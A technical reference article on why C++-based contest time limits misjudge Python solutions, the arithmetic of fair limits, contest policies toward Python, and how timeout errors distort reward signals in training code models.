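# C++ time limits and Python solutions in the training and testing of code models

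## Contest time limits and their use in training code models

Programs submitted to programming contests must be both correct and fast. Each problem has a time limit for each test, and the judge (the system that runs submitted programs and returns a verdict) stops and rejects any program that exceeds it. Organisers usually set these limits for C++ and similar languages, which a compiler turns into machine code before the program runs. Developers now train and test language models on the same problems, but the models write mostly in Python, which takes many times longer to run the same algorithm.

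A Python solution can time out even when its algorithm is good enough, as a complaint on Codeforces, a large contest site, shows. The user tan_delhi posted C++ and Python versions of a solution that used dynamic programming, a method that builds an answer from stored answers to smaller cases. The C++ version passed in 170 milliseconds, while the Python version received the verdict "time limit exceeded". One reply reported that Python could pass with PyPy, a faster interpreter, and quicker input and output, taking about 1,949 of the 2,000 milliseconds allowed. Another user got the code to pass after a slight change and blamed the timeout on its repeated calls to the print function.

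### What a contest problem contains

Contestants see a statement of the task, the input and output formats, the range of each variable and a few example tests, but not the hidden tests that decide the verdict. *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems* (Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues, 2023) explains that a program counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test within limits on time and memory. On CSES, a practice site, programs usually get one second and 512 MB per test, according to *Investigating the Energy Consumption of C++ and Java Solutions* (2024).

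An online judge compiles a submitted program if the language needs it, then runs it on each test and checks that it finishes without errors, stays within the limits and produces acceptable output. *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (Wasik, Antczak and colleagues, 2016) describes this procedure and adds that organisers set the time limit so that the best solution can finish on every test.

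Contests set a time limit because running code is a much easier way to check that an algorithm is efficient than reading it. For large inputs, running time depends mostly on how fast the number of steps grows with the input size, n. A good sorting method needs roughly n log n steps, where log n is the number of times n can be halved before reaching 1. A method that compares every item with every other needs about n² steps, and one that tries every triple needs about n³.

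| Input size n | n log n | n² | n³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 thousand | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 10,000 | 130 thousand | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| 100,000 | 1.7 million | 10 billion | 1,000 trillion |
| 1,000,000 | 20 million | 1 trillion | 1 million trillion |

Suppose a C++ program runs 100 million of these steps a second. With n at 100,000, the n log n method finishes in about 0.02 seconds and the n² method in 100 seconds, so a two-second limit easily separates them. With n at 1,000, both finish in a hundredth of a second or less, so both pass. A time limit therefore rejects the slow method only if the tests are large enough to push it past the limit.

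*PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of code written by language models, includes a typical failure. The task was to count the triples (a, b, c) of numbers from 1 to N for which a+b, b+c and c+a are all multiples of K. The model's program checked all N³ triples, which is a trillion when N = 10,000. A faster method follows from some algebra. If a+b and b+c are both multiples of K, so is their difference a−c, and the same holds for the other pairs. All three numbers must therefore leave the same remainder when divided by K, and twice that remainder must be a multiple of K, so the remainder is either 0 or, when K is even, K/2. A program can count the numbers with each of those remainders, cube the counts and add them. Both methods give the right answer, but only the second finishes within the time limit when N is large.

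Problem setters choose a time limit by timing their own reference solutions and allowing some margin, but the same program runs faster or slower depending on the processor, its caches and whatever else the machine is doing. Dietrich and Kostka (2025) write in *Virtual Time Measurement in Programming Contests* that accuracy within a few percent requires judging one program at a time on each machine, and that a solution close to the limit can get a different verdict when the judge runs it again. The Polish Olympiad in Informatics removes most of this variation by counting the machine instructions a program executes and converting the count into seconds. This doesn't help Python solutions, because Python's interpreter executes more instructions for the same work.

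### Why the same algorithm runs slower in Python

Growth rates leave out the time each step takes, which differs between the two languages. In *Python Solution TLE but Same Algorithm AC in C++* (2021), the Codeforces user PerfectoZ asked why an n log n algorithm timed out in Python at n = 100,000 when the same algorithm passed in C++. According to the table above, that is fewer than two million steps. Forum cases like this one cannot isolate the effect of the language, since slow input or a careless library call may also contribute, but the time per step is a large part of the explanation.

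CPython, the standard interpreter, translates a program into simple instructions called bytecode and, according to Real Python's *PyPy*, executes them one at a time. Arithmetic slows it further. In C++, a variable's type is fixed when the program is compiled, so the compiler can use a single machine instruction to add two 64-bit integers. A Python variable may hold anything, so CPython "boxes" each number in an object that also records its type. To add two numbers, the interpreter has to find both objects, check their types, choose the right kind of addition and usually create a third object for the result. In a loop, it repeats these steps on every pass. Stoico, Dragomir and Lago (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Performance and Energy Usage of Compiled Python*, likewise attribute Python's slowness partly to the language, with its dynamic typing, and partly to CPython.

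In *Behind Python*, Licona-Luque, Bosques-Palomo and colleagues (2026) give the best-controlled measurement of the slowdown factor, which is how many times longer Python takes than C++ to run the same algorithm on the same test. They wrote five algorithms from scratch in six languages, ran every version on the same pseudo-random inputs and checked that the outputs agreed. On an Apple laptop, CPython 3.14.3 took 149 to 463 times as long as C, with a geometric mean of 315. C++ stayed within about 2% of C, so the factors against C++ are nearly the same. The programs are plain numerical loops with no outside libraries, which is close to the worst case for Python.

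The Benchmarks Game's *Python 3 versus C++ g++* covers more varied work and lists timings for small programs submitted by volunteers. Its factors in the table below are ratios of total processor time between the fastest entries in each language, excluding those the site flags as possibly using hand-written vector instructions or similar low-level code.

| Task | Main work | C++ (s) | Python (s) | Slowdown factor | Source |
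|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | arithmetic in loops | 0.71 | 332 | 470 | Licona-Luque and colleagues |
| Genetic algorithm | loops with many branches | 0.72 | 109 | 151 | Licona-Luque and colleagues |
| mandelbrot | arithmetic in loops | 9.3 | 723 | 78 | Benchmarks Game |
| n-body | arithmetic in loops | 5.2 | 371 | 72 | Benchmarks Game |
| fannkuch-redux | permutations | 31 | 943 | 31 | Benchmarks Game |
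| binary-trees | creating many small objects | 3.5 | 101 | 29 | Benchmarks Game |
| pidigits | very large integers | 0.72 | 1.4 | 1.9 | Benchmarks Game |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the two sources used different machines and compilers, and volunteers' programs for the same task may take different steps. Averages are even less reliable. A much-cited ranking put Python at 71.9 times the running time of C, but van Kempen, Kwon and colleagues (2024) showed in *It's Not Easy Being Green* that the programs behind it differed in how many processor cores and which libraries they used. The ranking also put C++ at 56% slower than C, and the researchers traced that gap entirely to one text-matching task in which the C++ program used a slower library. No single slowdown factor fits contest solutions, which mix plain loops with sorting, dictionary lookups and reading input. Their slowdowns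 probably span much of the range in the table.

The bottom row is low because the heavy computation runs in compiled code. The same happens when a program calls Python's built-in sort, which CPython implements in C, so one call can sort a million numbers with little work by the interpreter. NumPy, the usual Python library for arrays, also relies on C routines. Van Kempen and colleagues found that NumPy multiplied two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices 84 times faster than a simple three-loop C++ program, because NumPy's routine uses several cores, vector instructions and a better memory layout. A Python program's speed therefore depends heavily on how much of its work runs in compiled code.

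PyPy speeds up the loops themselves by detecting which parts of a program run most often and compiling them to machine code while the program runs. PyPy (2026), the project's own release note, describes it as a drop-in replacement for CPython. Estimates of the gain vary widely. Stoico and colleagues ran seven single-threaded programs without outside libraries and found that the mean running time fell from 24.98 minutes to 2.36, with one program running 23 times faster. On another selection from the same collection, van Kempen and colleagues measured an average speedup of only about 1.25 times. The most likely reason for the difference is that van Kempen and colleagues chose the fastest available versions, some of which use outside libraries or several cores, leaving PyPy less to improve.

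Contest solutions look more like the first group, but they run for seconds where those programs ran for minutes, so the warm-up before compilation speeds them up takes a larger share of the time. Solutions can still time out under PyPy. In *Why difference in C++ and Python programs?*, IngaleAnkur10 (2019) reported timeouts under both interpreters on a problem where "almost equivalent" C++ passed. CPython is gaining a compiler of this kind too, with small effect so far. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Ken Jin, who put the gain in an early version of Python 3.15 at 5–6% on common Linux machines. Some contests allow Python more time. The Swiss Olympiad in Informatics allows four times as much, according to Huber in *Python on the SOI Grader*.

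### How verdicts become rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it produce answers, scoring them, and making the high-scoring answers more likely. Contest problems suit it because an automatic judge can score any number of programs. The model writes several programs for one problem, the judge runs each on the tests, and the training system turns each verdict into a number called the reward, usually 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. ICPC-style university contests also score each problem all or nothing, whereas the International Olympiad in Informatics gives partial credit.

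Many training methods then compare each program with the others in its group. If program i earns reward rᵢ and the group's average is r̄, training makes that program more or less likely in proportion to rᵢ − r̄. Suppose four of eight programs use the intended algorithm, two use brute force and two give wrong answers. With an accurate judge, the average is 0.5, so the four good programs get +0.5 and the rest get −0.5. If the limit is too short for Python and the four good programs time out, every reward and every difference is 0, so the model learns nothing from a problem it had solved. If the limit is so loose that brute force passes too, the average rises to 0.75, and training reinforces brute force as much as the intended algorithm, at +0.25 each.

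A reward of 0 after a timeout also doesn't identify the cause. *PROBE* attributes timeouts mostly to inefficient algorithms and faulty logic. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) goes further and treats any Python run over five seconds as a sign of an algorithm that scales badly. That inference may well be right for the tests it used, which were at most three public tests per problem and so probably small, though passing them is little evidence of efficiency. The inference is much weaker on full-sized tests. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), which tested models on university contest problems, notes that Python often times out even when the underlying algorithm is correct.

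The conflict would matter less if models wrote C++. *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark that accepts both languages, reports that most models use Python most often, while human contestants mainly use C++. When Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) let models choose their language in *CODEELO*, nearly all of them chose Python over 95% of the time. The reasons are less well documented. Python is plentiful in the public code that models learn from, and developers have sometimes added more of it on purpose. For example, one version of CodeGen, an early code model that Shirafuji and colleagues tested, had extra training on Python alone. Widely used benchmarks such as APPS and LiveCodeBench also score mainly Python, which gives developers a reason to favour it.

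### Errors in both directions

A false negative is a program that the judge should accept but rejects, such as a correct algorithm that times out only because it is in Python. A false positive is a program that the judge should reject but accepts. Some false positives give wrong answers on inputs that the tests happen to miss. Others, called slow positives, give right answers but use an algorithm too slow for the original contest. Loose time limits and tests that are too small both let slow positives through.

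Suppose a contest has a 2-second limit, and on the largest test the intended algorithm takes 0.1 seconds in C++ while a quadratic one takes 4 seconds. In C++, the intended algorithm passes and the quadratic one fails. If Python is 50 times slower, the intended algorithm takes 5 seconds in Python and fails too. Any limit long enough to accept it would also accept the quadratic algorithm in C++, and might accept a quadratic Python program whose inner loop runs inside NumPy at close to C++ speed. A quadratic program written with ordinary Python loops would take 200 seconds and still fail. The harm from a longer limit therefore depends on which programs are being tested and how much of their work runs in compiled code.

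## When one time limit can judge Python fairly: the arithmetic

A time limit treats Python fairly on a problem if every Python program with the intended algorithm finishes within it and every Python program with a slower algorithm exceeds it. Some problems have no such limit. Whether one exists depends on how far apart the two algorithms' running times are in C++ and how much the slowdown from C++ to Python varies between programs. The derivation below is this reference's own reasoning, not a published result.

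### The separation condition

Suppose that on the largest test the intended algorithm takes *a* seconds in C++ and the slow algorithm takes *b* seconds, so the time gap is *b* / *a*. In Python, either algorithm takes between sₘᵢₙ and sₘₐₓ times as long, depending on how much of the work runs in compiled code. The slowest Python program that uses the intended algorithm then takes sₘₐₓ × *a* seconds, and the fastest one that uses the slow algorithm takes sₘᵢₙ × *b* seconds. A fair limit L has to fall between them:

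sₘₐₓ × *a* ≤ L < sₘᵢₙ × *b*

There is room for L only if the left side is smaller than the right. Dividing both by *a* and by sₘᵢₙ gives the separation condition:

*b* / *a* > sₘₐₓ / sₘᵢₙ

One time limit can judge Python fairly only if the time gap exceeds the spread of the slowdown factors, meaning the largest factor divided by the smallest. The average slowdown doesn't matter. If every Python program took 50 times as long as its C++ version, the spread would be 1, and a judge could reproduce every C++ verdict by multiplying the C++ limit by 50, with slower judging as the only drawback. The conflict arises because the slowdown varies between programs for the same problem, as when one runs plain loops and another does most of its work inside NumPy.

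In the earlier example, the limit was 2 seconds, and in C++ the quadratic algorithm took 4 seconds and the intended one 0.1. With a slowdown factor of 50, the intended algorithm takes 5 seconds as a plain Python loop. A time multiplier of 4 raises the limit to 8 seconds, so the loop passes. But a Python version of the quadratic algorithm that uses NumPy calls, with a slowdown factor of 1.5, takes 6 seconds and also passes. Any limit from 5 seconds to just under 6 would separate the two, so the multiplier must be at least 2.5 and less than 3. The time gap here is 40 and the spread is 50 / 1.5, or about 33, so the condition holds narrowly.

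Suppose the quadratic algorithm takes 3 seconds in C++ instead of 4. It still fails the original limit in C++, so the contest works as before. In Python, its NumPy version takes 4.5 seconds and finishes before the correct loop. The gap has fallen to 30, below the spread, so no limit can accept the correct loop and reject the NumPy version.

| Python program | C++ time (s) | Slowdown factor | Python time (s) | 2 s limit | 5.5 s limit | 8 s limit |
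|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended algorithm, plain loop | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Slow algorithm, plain loop | 4 | 50 | 200 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Slow algorithm, NumPy | 4 | 1.5 | 6 | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Slightly faster slow algorithm, NumPy | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | rejects | accepts | accepts |

A separate limit for Python helps because it compares Python programs only with each other. Changing the interpreter can also help by lowering the top of the range. If PyPy cut the plain loop's factor from 50 to 10, the correct program would take 1 second, and even the harder version of the problem would leave plenty of room below 4.5 seconds.

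Using one range of factors for both algorithms is cautious, because only the largest factor among the intended programs and the smallest among the slow ones matter. Sometimes this helps Python. An intended solution that sorts its input and makes one pass over it may have a small factor, while the slow alternative has many branches that NumPy cannot speed up. The opposite is also common. Comparing every pair of numbers in an array translates easily into array operations, whereas a cleverer algorithm that traverses a tree or fills in a table one entry at a time often needs ordinary loops.

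The slowdown factor also assumes that both languages run the same algorithm, which similar source code doesn't guarantee. *Inflationary Constant Factors And Why Python is Faster Than C++* (Niknami, 2019) compares two identical, deeply nested trees using each language's built-in "less than" operator. Python took 0.0018 seconds and C++ took 4.1. The C++ library (in versions up to C++17) checks whether the first item is less than the second, then the reverse, and repeats both checks at every level of nesting, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Python tests for equality first, which keeps the work roughly proportional to the number of nodes. The ratio of about 0.0004 makes no sense as a slowdown factor because the two programs use different algorithms. Such differences can also make Python slower. A Python program that keeps removing the first item of a list moves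 all the remaining items each time, while a C++ queue does not. If that makes the program quadratic, a timeout may be the right verdict.

### Margins for error

A window of one second is narrow because running times vary. If they vary by 10% either way, the correct program in the first example may take 5.5 seconds and the slow one 5.4, so no limit can reliably separate them. Dietrich and Kostka describe the traditional remedy for borderline cases: run the solution several times and check whether any run fits within the limit. This protects correct programs, but it also gives a slow program near the limit several chances to pass. Repeated or isolated runs also take a lot of computing at the scale of model training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) needed more than 300 million program runs just to check the quality of the newly generated tests in *CodeContests+*, their dataset of contest problems.

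Contest setters leave wider margins. Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), a draft specification for contest problems, uses much the same inequality without the slowdown factors. By default, the limit must be at least twice the running time of the slowest program that the setters want to accept, and the fastest program that they want to time out must take at least 1.5 times the limit. The two running times must therefore differ by a factor of at least 3. If the setters supply no program that should time out, the format treats the second running time as infinite, and the rules guarantee no gap.

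A gap of 3 is the minimum, and many problems have a far larger one, but 3 is well short of the 33 that the example needs. Keeping the same margins for Python would triple the required gap to 100, so the slow algorithm would have to take at least 10 seconds in C++ when the intended one takes 0.1 seconds.

The format can also reveal the conflict before a contest starts. Suppose the setters add the 5-second Python loop to the programs they want to accept, and the 4-second C++ program to those they want to time out. The limit must now be at least 10 seconds and at most about 2.7 seconds. Kattis reports an error when no valid limit exists, so the setters would have to change the tests, alter the margins or give up on one of the two programs. They get no warning of the conflict if they test only C++ solutions.

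### Larger and smaller tests

Larger tests widen the time gap whenever the slow algorithm's running time grows faster than the intended one's. In the version of the example where no limit could separate the two algorithms, suppose the intended algorithm's time is proportional to n. Making n four times larger raises its time from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds in C++ and from 5 to 20 seconds in Python. The quadratic algorithm takes 16 times as long, rising from 3 to 48 seconds in C++ and from 4.5 to 72 seconds with NumPy. The gap in C++ grows from a factor of 30 to a factor of 120, and any limit between 20 and 72 seconds now works. Even with the default Kattis margins, the setters could choose a limit between 40 and 48 seconds.

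Tests this large take a long time to run. The smallest published version of CodeContests+ has about 25 tests per problem. If all of them were this large, eight correct Python programs would need 4,000 seconds of processor time, more than an hour, for one problem. One or two large tests are enough to catch a slow algorithm, so the actual time can be much lower. Slow programs add to it, because a judge has to let each one run up to the limit before stopping it.

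The running time needed to widen the gap depends on the two algorithms' growth rates. If the intended algorithm's time grows as n^p and the slow one's as n^q, multiplying n by k multiplies the gap by k^(q−p) and the intended algorithm's time by k^p. The table shows what it takes to make the gap four times as wide. The rows with logarithms start from n = 100,000.

| Intended algorithm | Slow algorithm | Increase in n | Increase in the intended algorithm's time |
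|---|---|---|---|
| n | n² | 4 times | 4 times |
| n log n | n² | 4.5 times | 5.1 times |
| n² | n³ | 4 times | 16 times |
| n√n | n² | 16 times | 64 times |
| n | n log n | 10¹⁵ times | 10¹⁵ times |

Larger tests therefore solve the problem easily when one algorithm is linear and the other quadratic, but they don't help when the two differ only by a logarithmic factor. The tests also can't exceed the largest n given in the problem statement. Setters can raise that maximum while writing the problem. People who build datasets from old contests usually inherit it, and can at best make sure their tests reach it.

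Many generated tests have only small inputs. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model can't directly write out a large input, such as a graph with a million vertices. Their system has the model write a generator program instead, along with about 20 commands that produce inputs from small to large.

Small tests can make a judge reject the intended algorithm and accept the one that the problem was meant to exclude. In the first version of the example, where the gap was 40, cutting n to a quarter reduces the gap to 10. The correct Python loop then takes 1.25 seconds and the quadratic NumPy program takes about 0.38, so only the NumPy program would pass a 1-second limit. A developer who shrinks the tests to save time, and then shortens the limit to match, could easily produce this result.

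### What wrong verdicts do to a training group

The group comparison described earlier is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train code models. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic rewards, give the full formula, which subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the standard deviation of its rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

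The result, Aᵢ, is called the advantage. (In practice, a tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.)

The earlier group of eight had four good programs, two slow ones and two with wrong answers. With fair verdicts, the average reward and σ are both 0.5, so each good program gets +1 and each of the others gets −1. If two of the good programs time out, only two rewards of 1 remain, so the average drops to 0.25 and σ to 0.433. Each good program that timed out now gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58, instead of +1. The two that passed get +1.73, so training more strongly reinforces whatever made them faster.

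| Verdicts | Good programs that pass | Good programs that time out | Slow programs | Wrong answers | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fair | +1 | none | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Two good programs time out | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0.5 |
| Slow programs pass too | +0.58 | none | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.5 |
| All good programs time out, nothing passes | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only slow programs pass | none | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.5 |

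These figures don't depend on the scale of the reward, because dividing by σ cancels it. They would be the same with the rewards Wang and colleagues used, +1 for passing and −1 for failing. Under Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out that division, a timeout turns an advantage of +0.5 into −0.25.

The last column uses a result from *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), which analyses how GRPO behaves when some verdicts are wrong. J is the share of good programs that the judge accepts minus the share of bad programs that it accepts. The average advantage of good programs exceeds that of bad ones by J / σ. In the second row of the table this is 0.5 / 0.433, or about 1.15, compared with 2 under fair judging, so training still favours good programs, but less strongly. When J is zero, training favours neither, and when J is negative, it favours bad programs. Rad and colleagues tested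 this by adding random errors to the verdicts while training a small model to write Python. The model's accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

The badly chosen 1-second limit on small tests would produce a negative J. The model would learn to replace a correct loop with a quadratic NumPy program because doing so would increase its reward.

The second and third rows have the same J, but in the experiments false positives did more harm than false negatives. According to Gupta and Joshi, Rad and colleagues obtained a final score of 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, with J at 0.3 both times and a score of 20.8 without errors. That counts slightly in favour of strict limits, but the added errors were random, whereas timeouts follow a pattern, and the false positives included wrong answers as well as slow programs.

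In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic errors in checking by training models on decimal arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the models learned to avoid that format and then improved almost as much as usual. One model switched to Chinese when the checker rejected every answer in English. A code model might likewise learn to avoid plain loops if some of its faster programs already pass. This could teach it to write efficient Python, or push it towards slow algorithms that happen to suit NumPy. If every Python version times out on a whole class of problems, the model has no passing program to switch to. Egashira and colleagues note that training on such a class can at best level off.

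False positives that followed a pattern did more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, nearly every answer earned a reward by about step 50, and progress stalled. Slow positives could have a similar effect. Once all eight programs pass, whether they use the intended algorithm or a slow one, every advantage is zero, so training does not favor the faster programs. This is only an analogy, because that study did not involve training a model on code.

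Xin (2026) points out in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* that a model may still change a little when every advantage is zero, because GRPO usually includes a separate term that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. Some developers use a variant called DAPO, which discards groups whose rewards are all the same. If a problem's correct Python solutions all time out, DAPO drops the problem from training, and developers can't easily distinguish it from one the model cannot solve unless they look at the discarded groups.

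Correct programs in the same group are likely to time out together, because they face the same tests and limit and often use the same algorithm in much the same style. If each of four correct programs had a 50% chance of timing out, all four would time out in one group in 16 if the chances were independent, but in half of the groups if the programs always passed or failed together. Xin measured this kind of clustering in nearly 25,000 groups of eight mathematics answers. The correlation between checker errors within a group was 0.53, so eight answers carried about as much information on those errors as 1.7 independent ones. Some of that correlation may reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than the form of the answers, and the figure for timeouts could well be different.

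### Which problems are at risk

Many problems easily meet the separation condition. At n = 100,000, the gap between an n log n algorithm and a quadratic one is a factor of about 6,000 if their steps take about the same time, which is far above any plausible spread for programs that solve the same problem. A judge with full-sized tests can therefore raise the limit generously for Python and still reject the quadratic algorithm.

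Problems are much harder to judge fairly when the fast and slow algorithms differ only by a logarithmic factor. At n = 100,000, n log n is only about 17 times n, and at a million it is about 20 times n. The slow algorithm may also have faster steps, which narrows the gap further. With a spread of 33, no limit works at any size a contest would use. On a judge that runs only plain loops under one interpreter, the spread might be 2 or 3 and a limit could still work, so whether a problem can be judged fairly also depends on the system.

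Heavy loops worsen the problem by raising the top of the range. An intended solution that fills a large table entry by entry is at risk mainly when the slow alternative is easy to write with array operations.

Correct Python can fail under a tight contest limit even when the problem has a wide gap. USACO Guide, a training site for programming contests, warns that a solution with the intended growth rate can time out under a tight limit if its steps are slow. Under a 2-second limit, a Python loop that runs 50 times slower than its C++ version passes only if the C++ version finishes within 0.04 seconds. Multiplying the limit by 4 raises that to 0.16 seconds. The Codeforces solution that took 170 milliseconds in C++ could have taken almost 12 times as long and still passed.

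The automatic limits in the Kattis format can leave much more room for Python on some problems than on others. If the setters don't choose a limit, the system by default takes the smallest whole number of seconds that satisfies the margins. An intended solution that runs in 0.02 seconds gets a 1-second limit, so a Python version can take up to 50 times as long. One that runs in 0.5 seconds also gets 1 second, so its Python version can take only twice as long. A longer limit for Python would let that second version pass if the time gap is wide. If the gap is narrow, the remaining choices are to run Python faster, enlarge the tests or ask for C++.

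## How programming contests treat Python

Contest organisers decide separately whether to give Python extra time and whether to guarantee that it can solve every problem. USACO, the US olympiad for school students, gives Python twice the C++ time limit but doesn't guarantee that Python can pass, according to USACO Guide. The jury of NWERC, the university contest for northwestern Europe, states one time limit per problem and guarantees that every problem is solvable in Python, according to NWERC's *Jury Advice* (2025).

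### One limit for every language

USACO Guide notes that Codeforces and CSES give Python no extra time, so a Python contestant there depends on how much room the problem setter left in the time limit. When the Codeforces user w0rth_it asked whether setters consider languages other than C++, one person replied that it depends, since considering only C and C++ is far more convenient than rewriting the same solutions in other languages and balancing the limit.

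dario2994, who set one of the main contests on Codeforces and another on AtCoder, a Japanese site, describes how a setter prepares a problem. After fixing the statement and the size of the input, the setter writes the optimal solution and, where appropriate, a naive one, then checks that the time limit is reasonable. The naive solution helps to catch a limit that is too loose. The checklist has no step for a second language, so a limit that is too tight for Python can go unnoticed unless a setter or tester happens to use Python.

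A time limit well above the C++ running time helps Python solutions, but it may not be enough. In *Test Cases Guide*, shashank21j recommends that the author's solution take a tenth of the limit, or about 0.2 seconds when the limit is 2 seconds. The guide also warns that a program that takes 2 seconds in C++ can take nearly 30 to 40 seconds in Python. At that ratio, a solution that takes 0.2 seconds in C++ would take 3 to 4 seconds in Python and exceed the 2-second limit.

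Codeforces contestants can choose between CPython and PyPy, and the choice can determine whether a solution passes. The organisers of ACPC, a contest judged on Codeforces, tell contestants that their code will often run two to four times slower under CPython. PyPy isn't always faster, though. The Codeforces post *PyPy slower than Python* describes a program that timed out under PyPy but passed "far within the time limit" under CPython. CodingNinja007 (2025), in *The Most Curious Travesty On Codeforces*, reports another PyPy timeout, on one of two submissions with the same code.

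### Fixed multipliers

Other organisers multiply the C++ limit by a fixed number. Aizu Online Judge, a Japanese practice site, is among the more generous. For one exercise in its introductory course, Shirafuji and colleagues report that C++ programs get 1 second and 131 MB of memory, while Python programs get 4 seconds and 655 MB. The Swiss Olympiad also multiplies the time limit by four, but Huber reports that it only doubles the memory limit.

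CodeChef, an Indian contest site, allows Python and Java twice the time limit, according to the forum post *How does the time limit work*. Problem setters can also adjust the multiplier for a particular problem. According to a reply in *A question about the SPOJ/Codechef online judge*, they can choose a time limit for each test file and a multiplier for each language.

Multipliers of 2 and 4 are far smaller than the slowdown factors measured for CPython, which ran from 29 to 470 on tasks dominated by ordinary Python code. The comparison is a little unfair because the C++ limit is usually longer than the C++ solution needs. A Python program passes if its slowdown factor is at most the time multiplier times the C++ margin, which is the limit divided by the C++ solution's running time. The table gives the largest slowdown factor that passes with a margin of 2, the minimum in the Kattis format,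 and with a margin of 10, which shashank21j recommends.

| C++ margin | No multiplier | Multiplier of 2 | Multiplier of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

Even the most generous combination would accept only the mildest of those slowdowns. It would cover the Benchmarks Game's binary-trees program, at 29, but not n-body, at 72. PyPy may make up the difference. If it ran n-body ten times faster, about the average speedup that Stoico and colleagues measured, the factor would fall to about 7, and a multiplier of 4 would be enough even with the smaller margin. If it ran n-body only two to four times faster, the range ACPC mentions, the factor would still be 18 to 36, and the program would need a wide margin as well as the multiplier. A multiplier that works under PyPy can therefore be far too small under CPython.

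USACO Guide illustrates this with Wormhole Sort, a problem from Silver, the second of USACO's four divisions. Java and Python both get twice the C++ time limit. The Java limit for this problem was 4 seconds, so Python's was also 4 seconds and the C++ limit was presumably 2 seconds.

| Program | Result |
|---|---|
| C++ | under 0.8 seconds |
| Java | over 3 seconds |
| Python, comparable to the C++ version | passes only the first five tests |
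| Python, same approach after optimisation | about 3.8 seconds |
| Python, different algorithm | about 1 second |

With double the time limit, a Python program could be about 5 times slower than the C++ solution and still pass, and the optimised program barely finishes in time. A contestant who translated the C++ solution directly into Python would have failed. The fastest Python program sorts the connections in the problem's graph once, with the built-in sort, and then merges groups of connected points. This was the easiest way to pass in Python, but it uses a technique from the Gold division, one level above the problem's own.

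USACO staff sometimes make sure that Bronze and Silver problems are solvable in Python, but USACO Guide cites a Bronze problem that Python solutions were not expected to pass, and describes Python as too slow for most Gold and Platinum problems. In a UC Riverside course that uses Codeforces, the instructors turned on a setting that lengthens the time limit for slower languages, which the platform's public contests don't use. They still guarantee only that a reasonable algorithm in C++ will pass, so students who use Python may fail the largest test.

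Republishing a problem can also remove the extra time. The oj.uz archive page *Olympiads Batch* lists a 2-second limit and states that, unlike the official contest, the archive gives Python and Java no additional time or memory. Anyone who copies that limit applies a stricter rule to Python than the original contestants faced.

### Limits based on the judges' own programs

ICPC, the main programming contest for universities, sets time limits by timing programs that the judges have written. *Guidelines for Producing a Programming Contest Problem Set* (Verhoeff, Furon and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Several judges solve each problem independently. If they want to exclude an inefficient approach, they also write a solution that uses it, and that solution must fail even when cleverly coded. The technical team then runs all these programs on the contest's own system and reports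 how long two of them take on their slowest test: the slowest solution the judges intend to accept and the fastest solution they consider too slow. The time limit is set between these two times.

The time limit depends partly on which languages the judges use for their own solutions. If every intended solution is in C++, the slowest may take 0.2 seconds, and a limit of 1 second looks generous. If the judges add a Python solution that takes 3 seconds, they must either raise the limit or decide that Python solutions do not have to pass.

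Verhoeff and colleagues sort the contest languages into three families: C and C++, Java and Kotlin, and Python. Every problem should have reference solutions from at least two families that run within the limits. ICPC has the same rule for its 2026 World Finals. Judges can satisfy the rule with C++ and Java alone, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular problem can be solved in Python within the limits. Verhoeff and colleagues acknowledge that some problems may be unsolvable in some languages.

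*Judging Details 2021* (2022), from ICPC's regional contest in Japan, told contestants that the judges had solved every problem in C++ and Java but not necessarily in Python. By ICPC's *Judging Details* (2024), the organisers had adopted the rule that judges must solve each problem in two of the three language families. A Python solution now counts towards that requirement, which gives judges a reason to write one, but contestants still don't know which problems have one.

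A single time limit for all languages is harder to set than a separate limit for Python, because the intended algorithm in Python must run faster than the slow algorithm in C++. The separation condition then requires the time gap to exceed Python's slowdown factor, not just the spread between Python programs. The earlier example fails this condition because its gap is 40 and its slowdown factor is 50.

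If PyPy cuts the factor to 10, the example passes, and a 2-second limit works for both languages even with the default Kattis margins. (Kattis also uses the term "time limit multipliers" in its changelog, but these are the safety margins around the judges' solutions, not extra time for Python.)

ICPC contests run Python under PyPy. According to ICPC's *Programming Environment*, "Python 3" at the World Finals means PyPy, and the memory limit, which includes the interpreter, is the same for every language. The Japanese regional also uses PyPy, and its list of available modules doesn't include NumPy. Without NumPy, contestants can't write the fast quadratic programs discussed in the last section, so the judges have an easier task than those who judge Python with NumPy installed.

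The judging software matters less than these choices. The Japanese regional and NWERC both use DOMjudge, and DOMjudge (2024) defines a timeout as exceeding the maximum time allowed for the problem. Yet NWERC promises Python contestants much more than the Japanese regional does. Its jury guarantees that every problem is solvable in C++, Python, Java and Kotlin, and NWERC (2024) made the same promise a year earlier. The judging machines are identical to the contestants' computers, so a team can time a Python program on a large input before submitting it.

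### Why a tested Python solution is stronger than a multiplier

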